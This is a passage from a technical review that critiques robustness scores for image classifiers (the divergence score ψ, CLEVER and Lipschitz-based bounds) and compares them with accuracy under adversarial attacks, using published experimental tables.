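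This weakness was already known from a very similar quantity. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) defined "local distributional smoothness" as minus the largest KL divergence that a perturbation of limited ℓ2 norm can cause in the network's ordinary output probabilities. Apart from the normalisation and the choice of norm, ψ is minus one divided by this quantity. Miyato and colleagues added it to the training objective so that the network learned to keep its output stable around each training example.

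Miyato and colleagues tracked their smoothness measure during training on two synthetic datasets, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. It started close to zero, its best possible value, because an untrained network gives nearly the same probabilities everywhere. It then fell rapidly in ordinary training and slowly in training that rewarded smoothness. The second kind of training ended with a much lower test error, so the smoother trained networks performed better, but the untrained networks were the smoothest of all. They cautioned that a high value does not imply a good decision boundary, since smoothing the network everywhere also raises the value but reduces accuracy.

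They also derived a formula for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. Let p be the probability of one class, θ the weight vector and ε the budget. Using ordinary probabilities, their approximation gives

$$\psi \approx \frac{2}{p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\,\|\theta\|^2}.$$

The norm of θ is the slope of the model's single logit, so for small budgets ψ mostly measures slope. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, ψ is about 310 when the slope is 2 and 1,250 when the slope is 1. The distance to the boundary is 0.69 in the first case and 1.39 in the second, so here ψ and robustness rise together. The boundary is flat in both cases although ψ differs, which confirms that ψ does not measure boundary curvature.

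### What the normalisation removes

If ψ used softmax probabilities, it would depend on the scale of the logits, like the slope-based scores of the previous section. Yu and colleagues introduced their normalisation to prevent this. They tested it on a small convolutional network (ConvNet) and a ResNet18, presumably the CIFAR-10 models from their other tests. They multiplied or divided the weights and biases of the last layer by 100, which changes no prediction.

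| Network | Version of ψ | Original | Logits × 100 | Logits ÷ 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNet, normal training | softmax | 0.96 | 0.012 | 1,678 |
| ConvNet, normal training | normalised | 58.3 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| ConvNet, adversarial training | softmax | 39.6 | 5.33 | 377,443 |
| ConvNet, adversarial training | normalised | 182.5 | 183.1 | 177.4 |
| ResNet18, normal training | softmax | 0.96 | 0.010 | 3,179 |
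| ResNet18, normal training | normalised | 110.9 | 110.8 | 102.5 |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | softmax | 17.1 | 0.158 | 128,089 |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | normalised | 193.0 | 192.6 | 172.5 |

The softmax version is useless for comparing networks because its score depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing the logits of the undefended ConvNet by 100 raises its score to 1,678, over 40 times the score of the adversarially trained ConvNet at its original scale. A measure of the sharpness of the loss, which Yu and colleagues adapted from research on flat minima, has the same problem. The same division lowers the undefended ConvNet's sharpness from 22.7 to 0.095, below the adversarially trained ConvNet's 0.43.

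The normalised scores change very little in most rows, but they should not change at all. Dividing by the largest absolute logit cancels any common factor exactly, so the search maximises the same function at all three scales. The drop from 193.0 to 172.5 for the adversarially trained ResNet18 therefore most likely comes from the search itself. If the same images were used at both scales, the search found larger divergences at the reduced scale than at the original one, so the original score was at least 12% too high.

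A more serious gap is that the normalisation removes scaling but not shifts. Adding the same number to every logit changes no prediction, softmax probability or value of S, but it does change ψ. Yu and colleagues did not test this, but a small example can show it. Suppose a network has three classes, and the change with the largest divergence swaps the top two logits, from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0). The normalised probabilities go from 6/13, 4/13 and 3/13 to 4/13, 6/13 and 3/13. The divergence is (2/13) ln 1.5, or 0.062, and ψ is about 16.

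| Logits before | Logits after | ψ with softmax | ψ normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | 0.69 | 16 |
| (300, 100, 0) | (100, 300, 0) | 0.005 | 16 |
| (13, 11, 10) | (11, 13, 10) | 0.69 | 456 |
| (103, 101, 100) | (101, 103, 100) | 0.69 | about 31,000 |

Adding 100 to every logit raises ψ by a factor of almost 2,000, even though the network makes the same mistake on the same altered image. After the shift, the logits differ by only 1% or 2% of the largest one, so the normalised probabilities are all close to one third whatever the input. The normalisation replaces softmax's arbitrary dependence on the scale of the logits with an arbitrary dependence on shifts, which do not affect softmax on its own.

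Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a shift of 100, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between logits and doesn't push their common level up or down. Still, anyone could get a high score by editing the biases of the last layer, and smaller differences in the common level could distort comparisons between architectures. Subtracting the average logit before dividing would fix the problem. In the example, ψ would then be 2.7 with or without the shift.

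The score also depends on the number of classes. If the network in the example has ten classes instead of three, and the additional logits are all zero, the same swap gives a ψ of 42. With 1,000 classes it gives about 3,700. Each additional class receives a share of the total probability even though its logit is zero, so the two classes that swap places account for less of the output. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable, and the number of classes probably explains much of why Yu and colleagues obtained scores above 100,000 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and scores between 58 and 193 on CIFAR-10.

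The score also has a problem when the logit with the largest absolute value is negative, because that class then gets a normalised probability of exactly zero. If a change turns the logits (3, 1, −2) into (3, 1, −4), the divergence is infinite and ψ is zero, although the margin is 2 before and after. An implementation would have to add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the score would then depend on that constant.

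### The search is a kind of attack

Nobody can compute the maximum in the definition exactly for a large network, so Yu and colleagues estimated it by gradient ascent on the KL divergence. PGD follows the same procedure but maximises a different quantity. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists a search of this type, the virtual adversarial method, among its attacks. But Nicolae and colleagues explain that the method is meant to produce training examples that make a network's output smoother, not to cause misclassification.

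The divergence between an output and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient at the unaltered image is also zero. A gradient ascent that starts there has no direction to follow. Miyato and colleagues therefore approximated the divergence with a quadratic function, ½ rᵀHr for a change r. The worst direction is then the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. To find it, they took a random direction d, computed the gradient of the divergence a tiny step along d, rescaled that gradient to length one and used it as the new d. One round was enough in their experiments. Yu and colleagues did not report their starting point, step size or number of steps, so it is hard to judge how thorough their search was.

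If the search stops at a local maximum, it underestimates the largest divergence and overestimates ψ. Finding only half of the true maximum doubles the score. An incomplete search therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, just as a weak attack does. The risk is greatest when a network masks the gradients of the logits themselves. A function made of tiny flat steps, like the one in the dispute over slope-based scores, would give the ascent no gradient to follow.

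A tester has to choose a norm, a budget and a search procedure, and any of these choices can change ψ, although Yu and colleagues described their evaluation as "invariant to different test settings". They used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for ImageNet, the same as in their attacks. A successful attack also produces an altered image that anyone can feed to the network, whereas ψ reduces the result of the search to a number. One could check whether the altered image found by the search also fools the network, but that would be an ordinary test of accuracy under attack.

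They also presented ψ as requiring little computation. With batches of 1,000 images or fewer, their estimates varied by less than 10% on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10, so they did not need the whole test set. But accuracy under attack can also be estimated from 1,000 images, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. A step of the ascent also takes about as much computation as a step of PGD, since both need one forward and one backward pass through the network.

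A few extremely stable images can dominate the average ψ, because ψ is the reciprocal of the divergence. If 999 images have a ψ of 60 and one has a ψ of 100,000, the average is 160, which is close to what the adversarially trained networks scored on CIFAR-10. The small variation between batches suggests that such extreme images were rare in these experiments, or that Yu and colleagues averaged the divergences before taking the reciprocal. They did not say whether they averaged before or after this step.

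### How the scores compare with accuracy under attack

Yu and colleagues compared ψ with accuracy under two 30-step attacks, one using the cross-entropy loss (PGD) and the other using the Carlini-Wagner loss. They tested undefended networks, networks with PGD-based adversarial training, and networks with an intermediate defence. The intermediate defence was an earlier, weaker form of adversarial training on MNIST and gradient regularisation on CIFAR-10. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the input.

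| Dataset and network | Defence | ψ | PGD | Carlini-Wagner loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 73.4 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected | weaker adversarial training | 80.4 | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD adversarial training | 297.2 | 82.9% | 80.3% |
| MNIST, LeNet | none | 93.8 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, LeNet | weaker adversarial training | 264.7 | 51.8% | 46.2% |
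| MNIST, LeNet | PGD adversarial training | 958.4 | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | none | 58.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | gradient regularisation | 86.5 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | PGD adversarial training | 182.6 | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | 67.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | gradient regularisation | 77.8 | 18.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | PGD adversarial training | 162.7 | 44.3% | 43.1% |
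| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | none | 59.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | gradient regularisation | 77.9 | 18.6% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | PGD adversarial training | 142.4 | 39.1% | 38.8% |

Within each architecture, ψ ranks the three networks in the same order as both attacks do. This is better evidence than the two-network comparison behind the 2018 indicator, because it includes networks of intermediate robustness. The test is still fairly easy, because the three networks usually differ by more than 15 points of accuracy, and one would expect gradient regularisation and adversarial training to stabilise the output.

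Yu and colleagues also wanted ψ to work for "models with different structures and parameter scales", but in their own table it does not. Among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the ConvNet has the highest ψ, 182.6, with a PGD accuracy of 39.6%. ResNet18 has a lower ψ, 162.7, but a higher accuracy, 44.3%. Choosing the network with the better ψ would therefore mean losing 4.7 points of accuracy under attack.

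ψ puts the three networks with gradient regularisation in exactly the wrong order. The ConvNet has the highest ψ and the lowest accuracy, and ResNet18 has the lowest ψ and the highest accuracy. Among the defended CIFAR-10 networks, six pairs have the same defence but different architectures, and ψ and PGD accuracy give opposite orders for four of them. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as a ψ of 77.8 against 77.9. But if ψ were comparable across architectures, its order should match that of PGD accuracy more often on the pairs with clear differences.

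The scores are also inconsistent between tables. The undefended ResNet18 has a ψ of 67.9 in the comparison with attacks and 110.9 in the rescaling test, while the adversarially trained ResNet18 has 162.7 and 193.0 respectively. The ConvNet's scores are nearly identical in the two tables, so a general change of method seems unlikely. Perhaps Yu and colleagues used different trained copies of ResNet18 or different search settings, but they did not explain the difference.

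The difference between the scores is large enough to change the conclusions. With a score of 110.9, the undefended ResNet18 would outrank the one with gradient regularisation (77.8), even though PGD fools the undefended network on every image and fails on 18.7% of images for the regularised one. With a score of 193.0, the adversarially trained ResNet18 would outrank the ConvNet, and the ranking of the two architectures would then agree with the attack results. The choice of test images can hardly explain the difference, since it changed the CIFAR-10 scores by less than 5%, and 110.9 is 63% more than 67.9.

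For MNIST, Yu and colleagues proposed grades based on these results. A ψ below 100 means "vulnerable" (less than 30% accuracy under attack), between 100 and 270 "fairly robust" (30% to 60%), and above 270 "robust" (more than 60%). All six MNIST networks in the table get the grade that matches their accuracy, but only because the limits come from the same experiments. Only one network scored between 100 and 270, and its score of 264.7 is just below the upper limit. The fully connected network with PGD adversarial training scored 297.2, only 12% more, but its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner loss was 34 percentage points higher. Yu and colleagues did not offer grades for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because no network was robust enough on those datasets to fill the upper grades.

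### The cases where PGD misled

The best evidence for ψ comes from defences that made PGD fail without making the network robust. Yu and colleagues tested two of them, defensive distillation and gradient inhibition. Both make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish.

| Dataset | Defence | PGD | Carlini-Wagner loss | ψ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | none | 3.5% | 0.5% | 89.8 |
| MNIST | distillation | 97.1% | 0.0% | 70.5 |
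| MNIST | gradient inhibition | 97.8% | 0.0% | 87.0 |
| MNIST | PGD adversarial training | 92.3% | 90.3% | 958.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.1% | 0.0% | 58.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD adversarial training | 39.6% | 38.7% | 182.6 |

The ranking by ψ is correct in the respect that matters most here, since it puts adversarial training well ahead of everything else on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, PGD would rank distillation far above adversarial training, at 72.3% against 39.6%. ψ reverses that order, with 60.5 for distillation and 182.6 for adversarial training, and puts distillation barely above the undefended network's 58.3. On MNIST, the other two defences score slightly lower than the undefended network.

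These defences did not mislead the search for ψ because they mask gradients through the softmax and logarithm in the cross-entropy loss, and the normalised output uses neither. Scaling up the logits is enough to stop PGD with cross-entropy, but it does not affect the search for ψ. The Carlini-Wagner loss also avoids softmax. The success of ψ in these cases is therefore a reason to work with logits, which an attack can do as well as a score can.

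The softmax version of ψ may itself have been affected by masked gradients. When the logits are very large, multiplying them by a constant should multiply the divergence by about the same constant. In the rescaling test, multiplying the logits by 100 reduced the softmax score by a factor of about 80 to 110 for three of the networks. For the adversarially trained ConvNet, the score fell by a factor of only about 7, from 39.6 to 5.33. The search may have got stuck on images where the softmax probabilities had become exactly 0 or 1, and so missed the largest divergences.

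The Carlini-Wagner loss also proved PGD wrong. Suppose a tester has only two results for the distilled CIFAR-10 network, a PGD accuracy of 72.3% and a ψ of 60.5. The results conflict, and the tester can't tell from the score which one is misleading. A low ψ could come from large changes that leave every prediction intact, as in the example of the network that became more confident in its prediction of a cat. The attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss found adversarial examples for essentially all of the test images. Without it, Yu and colleagues could not have known that ψ was right, but a tester who has run that attack already has the answer and doesn't need ψ.

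The small differences between scores are hard to interpret. Gradient inhibition raised ψ on CIFAR-10 by 20%, from 58.3 to 70.0, but accuracy under the stronger attack remained at 0.1%. For ResNet18, gradient regularisation raised ψ by only 15%, from 67.9 to 77.8, yet accuracy rose to 17.5%.

### The ImageNet model

Yu and colleagues included the adversarially trained ImageNet network from the first section as another case in which PGD gave misleading results. Its accuracy was 45.7% under PGD but 12.5% under the Carlini-Wagner loss, compared with 7.3% and 4.6% for an undefended network. Adversarial training raised ψ by about 35%, from 170,000 to 230,000. Yu and colleagues attributed the gap between the attacks to vanishing gradients, as with distillation.

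The network came from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which combined adversarial training with blocks that filter noise out of a network's internal features. Their best network kept 42.6% accuracy after 2,000 steps of PGD, and the version without the filtering blocks kept 39.2%. If their attack had been failing because gradients vanished, the loss function might be to blame, but Xie and colleagues also used targeted attacks, both in training and in testing. For each image, the attack tried to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack only has to produce some wrong answer, which is much easier when there are 999 of them, including many that closely resemble the right one.

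Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested the published networks with untargeted and targeted attacks on the first 1,000 test images, again at 16/255. Both attacks used differences between logits, so a saturated softmax could not hide the gradients. The untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 6.3% for the network without filtering blocks and 7.5% for the one with them. The targeted attack produced its chosen class for only 40% and 38% of images, respectively. Changing only the attacker's goal therefore makes the same networks look either moderately robust or almost defenceless.

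Yu and colleagues did not say whether their PGD attack on ImageNet was targeted. If it was targeted and the attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss was not, the gap between 45.7% and 12.5% may come from the difference in goals, and the case would not belong with distillation. Either way, 45.7% greatly overstates how well the network resists an attacker who will accept any wrong answer, and the results of Qin and colleagues suggest that even 12.5% was too high.

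The modest rise in ψ fits that picture better than the PGD accuracy does. But a rise of 35% is hard to interpret on this dataset, because Yu and colleagues measured only two ImageNet networks, and the 20% rise from gradient inhibition on CIFAR-10 brought no robustness. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, which ψ does not reflect. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, the accuracy of a ResNet-152 on these images fell from 78.9% to 62.3%.

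## Scores based on slope, and the dispute over CLEVER

A prediction is safe within a radius of γ/L, where γ is the margin and L is the steepest slope near the input. Computing the margin takes one pass through the network, but the steepest slope could be anywhere in the region around the input. Computing that slope exactly is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so it is infeasible for large networks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating the steepest slope by random sampling. They named their score CLEVER, for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness".

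### How CLEVER works

CLEVER compares the predicted class with one rival class at a time. Let g be the difference between their two logits. In the original experiments, the algorithm ran as follows for each image:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R = 5 around the image, compute the gradient of g at each point, and keep the largest gradient norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima.
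3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
4. Take the upper endpoint of that distribution, a, as the steepest slope. The score is g/a at the image, or R if that is smaller.

If the attacker will accept any wrong class, the algorithm runs once for each wrong class and keeps the smallest score. It uses the ℓ2 norm of the gradient when changes to the input are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient when they are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

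The distribution is needed because the steepest point in the ball is probably not among the samples, so the largest sampled slope is probably too low. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, helps to extrapolate. If the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit:

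$$G(y) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right] \quad \text{for } y < a.$$

G(y) is the probability that a batch maximum is at most y, and b and c set the width and shape of the curve. If the maxima lay between 8 and 9.5 and thinned out in a way that suggested a limit of 10, a margin of 2 would give a score of 2/10 = 0.2.

A statistical test found the reverse Weibull distribution compatible with the maxima for at least 93% of images in every setting. But a good fit only shows that the distribution matches the sampled slopes, so it can't rule out a steeper spot that random sampling almost never hits.

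CLEVER's choice of sample points makes this concern serious. In thousands of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ2 radius of 5, the chance that a random point in the ball lies within 4.95 of the image is about 4 in 100 trillion. CLEVER therefore measures slopes on images with heavy random noise, typically about 23 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value. Attacks on the same networks succeeded with smaller changes, averaging 0.15 to 2.1 in length. The true maximum slope over the whole ball would still give a valid radius, because the ball includes the points close to the image, but an estimate from samples that all lie far from the image does not have this guarantee.

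CLEVER has two advantages over the divergence score ψ. It includes the margin, so its result is a distance directly comparable to the size of an attack's perturbation. Its score also stays the same if all logits are multiplied by a constant or the same number is added to each.

CLEVER is slow to compute, however. On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. For one image and one rival class, 500 batches would take about 24 minutes on MobileNet and 74 minutes on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough. Even with 50, running the algorithm separately for all 999 rivals of an ImageNet image would take about 40 hours on MobileNet.

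### Comparison with attack distances

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks and compared each score with the size of the change an attack needed to succeed. The table shows average ℓ2 results for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which always reached its target class. The target was either the runner-up class or a random wrong class.

| Network | Runner-up: attack | Runner-up: CLEVER | Random: attack | Random: CLEVER |
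| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.128 | 1.383 | 1.833 | 1.432 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 | 2.005 | 1.227 |
| MNIST, distillation | 1.542 | 1.330 | 2.240 | 1.340 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.262 | 0.599 | 0.673 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 0.296 | 0.220 | 0.624 | 0.307 |
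| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.303 | 0.103 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.603 | 0.439 |

A true lower bound can't exceed the distance of a successful attack. In 18 of the 22 comparisons, the average score is below the attack distance, often by less than half, so it is neither trivially small nor obviously wrong. In the other four, the average score is above the attack distance, so CLEVER overestimated the robustness of at least some of those images. For the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the score is more than twice the attack distance, although nobody had tried to mask that network's gradients.

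The averages also don't show errors on individual images. The score exceeded the ℓ2 attack distance on 15% to 25% of images for Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and on at most 4% for the other two ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues described the differences between the score and the attack distance as fairly small.

The score is not reliable for ranking networks either. Researchers had proposed bounded ReLUs, activations that stop rising above a cap, as a defence. On MNIST, with the runner-up class as the target, CLEVER gave a network with bounded ReLUs a score of 1.583, against 0.987 for the ordinary convolutional network, but the attack needed a slightly smaller change for the bounded network. Perhaps many of its units were above the cap at the noisy sample points, where they contribute no gradient. For random targets on ImageNet, CLEVER ranked the three networks in the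 opposite order to the attack, although the attack distances differed by less than 10%.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that the score can fail completely. Take any fragile network and round its input first with a staircase function:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}.$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1, this rounds each value up to the next standard brightness level. Digital images are already stored in these levels, so the staircase doesn't change a photograph or an adversarial example stored as one, and the network remains as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random sample point almost never lands exactly on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, as it would be for a constant network, and CLEVER gives the maximum score,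 R.

CLEVER relies on the slope being bounded, and jumps violate this assumption. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the slope finite. As the ramps get narrower, the probability that any sample lands on one tends to zero.

The ramps have to be extremely narrow, though. For a CIFAR-10 image, 512,000 samples contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps take up more than about one part in 1.6 billion of the staircase, at least one of those values will probably land on a ramp, where the slope is enormous, and that lowers the score. In 32-bit arithmetic, a ramp narrow enough for the samples to miss is usually narrower than the gap between neighbouring numbers, so it behaves like a jump again.

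Goodfellow next argued that this problem is universal on a computer. Rounding turns every function into a series of tiny jumps, so strictly only a network with constant output meets the assumption. In practice, the more likely problem is that sigmoid units inside a network saturate and their gradients round to zero. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so someone who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

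Goodfellow summed up the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER was meant to avoid the overestimates that weak attacks produce, but masked gradients can make its scores too high as well.

### The reply and what it settles

In their paper on extensions of CLEVER, Weng and colleagues replied that the score is a tool for designers, who know how their own network processes its input. A designer can therefore replace a staircase function with a differentiable stand-in when computing gradients. The network still receives the rounded image, but the gradient is calculated as if the rounding had a slope of 1. The technique comes from Athalye and colleagues' paper on obfuscated gradients.

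On numerical failures, they also noted that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax can't mask the gradient. They added that CLEVER computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies each layer's derivative formula and so avoids the rounding problem that arises when slopes are estimated from differences between nearby outputs.

They tested the stand-in with 100 images on a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet. The two input transformations were JPEG compression and a reduction of each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, which is a coarse step function.

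| Rival class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%. Without the stand-in, the 3-bit staircase would have raised them to the maximum. So a staircase doesn't have to inflate the score if the tester knows about it.

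But the score computed with a stand-in is not a lower bound for the network with the staircase. With 3-bit colour, raising a pixel value just below a step by one brightness level raises the value the network receives by 32 levels. With the stand-in, the received value rises by only one level. An attacker who picks pixels close to a step could therefore succeed with a smaller change than the score suggests.

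The paper's other experiment, described earlier, compares the safe radii from maximum slope (first-order CLEVER) with those from slope plus curvature (second-order CLEVER). It doesn't address the objection, because the tanh network had no defence that masks gradients.

| Rival class | First-order CLEVER | Second-order CLEVER | Attack distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 |
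| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 |

All the averages are below the attack distances, as they should be. Weng and colleagues concluded that the two versions agree, but mainly their averages do. For the least likely class, the first-order score was higher on 54% of images, by 47% on average, and the second-order score was higher on the rest, by 44% on average. The second-order version doesn't protect against a staircase either, because the curvature at the sampled points is also zero.

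The reply therefore deals with masking that someone has noticed and can work around. A tester who knows about the staircase could use the same stand-in in an ordinary attack, so CLEVER has no advantage there. The reply doesn't cover sigmoid units that saturate in the middle of a network, which also block the gradients of the logits. It also doesn't turn the estimate into a bound, and the original results for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network show that this matters even without masking.

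The silent failure is partly avoidable, because anyone who looks at the 500 maxima would notice if they were all zero. Gradients that are merely too small are much harder to notice.

### Attempts to measure gradient masking

A tester could use a measure of gradient masking to decide when to distrust a slope score. Gomes tried five such measures on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, and two worked best. One compares the direction of the change found by one-step FGSM with the direction found by PGD. The similarity is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The other measure compares the changes that PGD has reached after successive steps.

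| Network | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | FGSM–PGD similarity | Loss gradient norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD adversarial training (8/255) | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.020 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.022 |
| FGSM adversarial training (16/255) | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.742 |
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.068 |

Among the three defended networks, the similarity falls as the gap between the weak and the strong attack grows. But the undefended network has the lowest similarity. A low value therefore shows that the gradient at the image poorly predicts the surface around it, which is also true of ordinary fragile networks. Gomes cautioned that the values depend on the architecture, so a tester first needs a reference value from a robust network of the same type.

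Gradient masking does not always make gradients small. The network trained on FGSM examples has loss gradients 36 times as large as those of the PGD-trained network, but they point in directions that don't help an attacker. A slope score would probably rate this network as fragile, which is correct. Masking can mislead CLEVER mainly when gradients vanish.

### Measured slopes across training methods

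Random sampling is not the only way to estimate a local Lipschitz constant. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for it with a procedure like PGD. For each image x, the search looks for the point x′ within the budget that maximises

$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_\infty},$$

where f is the network's vector of outputs. The constant they reported is the average over test images. As with ψ, a weak search makes a network look smoother than it is.

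They compared these constants with accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with fewer classes. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also rewards stable output, and its parameter β sets the weight of that reward.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: constant | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | Restricted ImageNet: constant | Restricted ImageNet: accuracy under attack |
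| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

Ordinary training produces by far the steepest and least robust networks on both datasets, and the most robust networks have fairly low constants. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also reports smaller constants for adversarial than for ordinary training.

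The constant predicts robustness poorly in the middle of the range. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and adversarial training have almost the same constant, but adversarial training has twice the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has more than twice the constant of gradient regularisation, yet its accuracy is 18 points higher.

A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' constant measures only the slope and leaves out the margin, which is the correct class's lead over the other classes. They proved that a prediction is safe within a radius r if no output changes by more than 1 within that radius and the correct class leads every other class by at least 2. Their constant also counts changes in all the outputs, including changes that don't help an attacker.

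A very smooth network can be less robust because it is less accurate on ordinary images. On MNIST, with the smaller of two architectures, a network trained with TRADES (β = 6) had a Lipschitz constant of 2.9, compared with 8.8 for one trained with adversarial training. The smoother network classified only 97.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.3% for the other, and its accuracy under attack was also lower, at 93.7% compared with 97.2%.

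The constant tracked accuracy under attack better when Yang and colleagues kept the training method the same and added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Their results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, allow ten comparisons with and without dropout. In nine, accuracy under attack moved in the opposite direction to the constant. The exception was ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where the constant fell from 426 to 384 but accuracy under attack stayed at 0%. When dropout was added to TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the constant fell from 13.1 to 8.1 and accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. With adversarial training, the constant rose from 26.2 to 31.6 and accuracy fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%. Measured slope may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one network than for comparing different defences.

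### Guaranteed bounds on the slope

If an estimate of the slope is too low, the calculated safe radius is too large. Dividing the margin by an upper bound on the slope always gives a valid radius. The simplest upper bound is the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices, since each matrix can multiply the size of a change by at most its norm and a ReLU never increases it.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed how loose this product can be. The function |x| has a slope of at most 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the first layer of that network has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and the second has an ℓ∞ norm of 2, so the product is 2.

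They proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product of layer norms below 2. The proof adds up all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. This total can't exceed twice the product of the layer norms. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the ends contribute 1 each, so the total is 4 and the product must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has a total of 20, so its product must be at least 10, although its maximum slope is still 1.

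Penalising the product during training therefore penalises bends in the function as well as steepness. When Huster and colleagues did this on MNIST, the guarantees improved at first. A stronger penalty then reduced ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped improving the guarantees. Extra layers helped little. A tighter bound that treats two layers together is exact for |x| but still loose for functions that oscillate.

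The looseness comes from the method of calculation, since good classifiers with low slope exist in principle. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. A classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image can therefore have a low slope and resist changes of up to about 0.106, over three times the usual limit. Huster and colleagues proved a similar result, but warned that the function in their proof would probably generalise poorly to new images.

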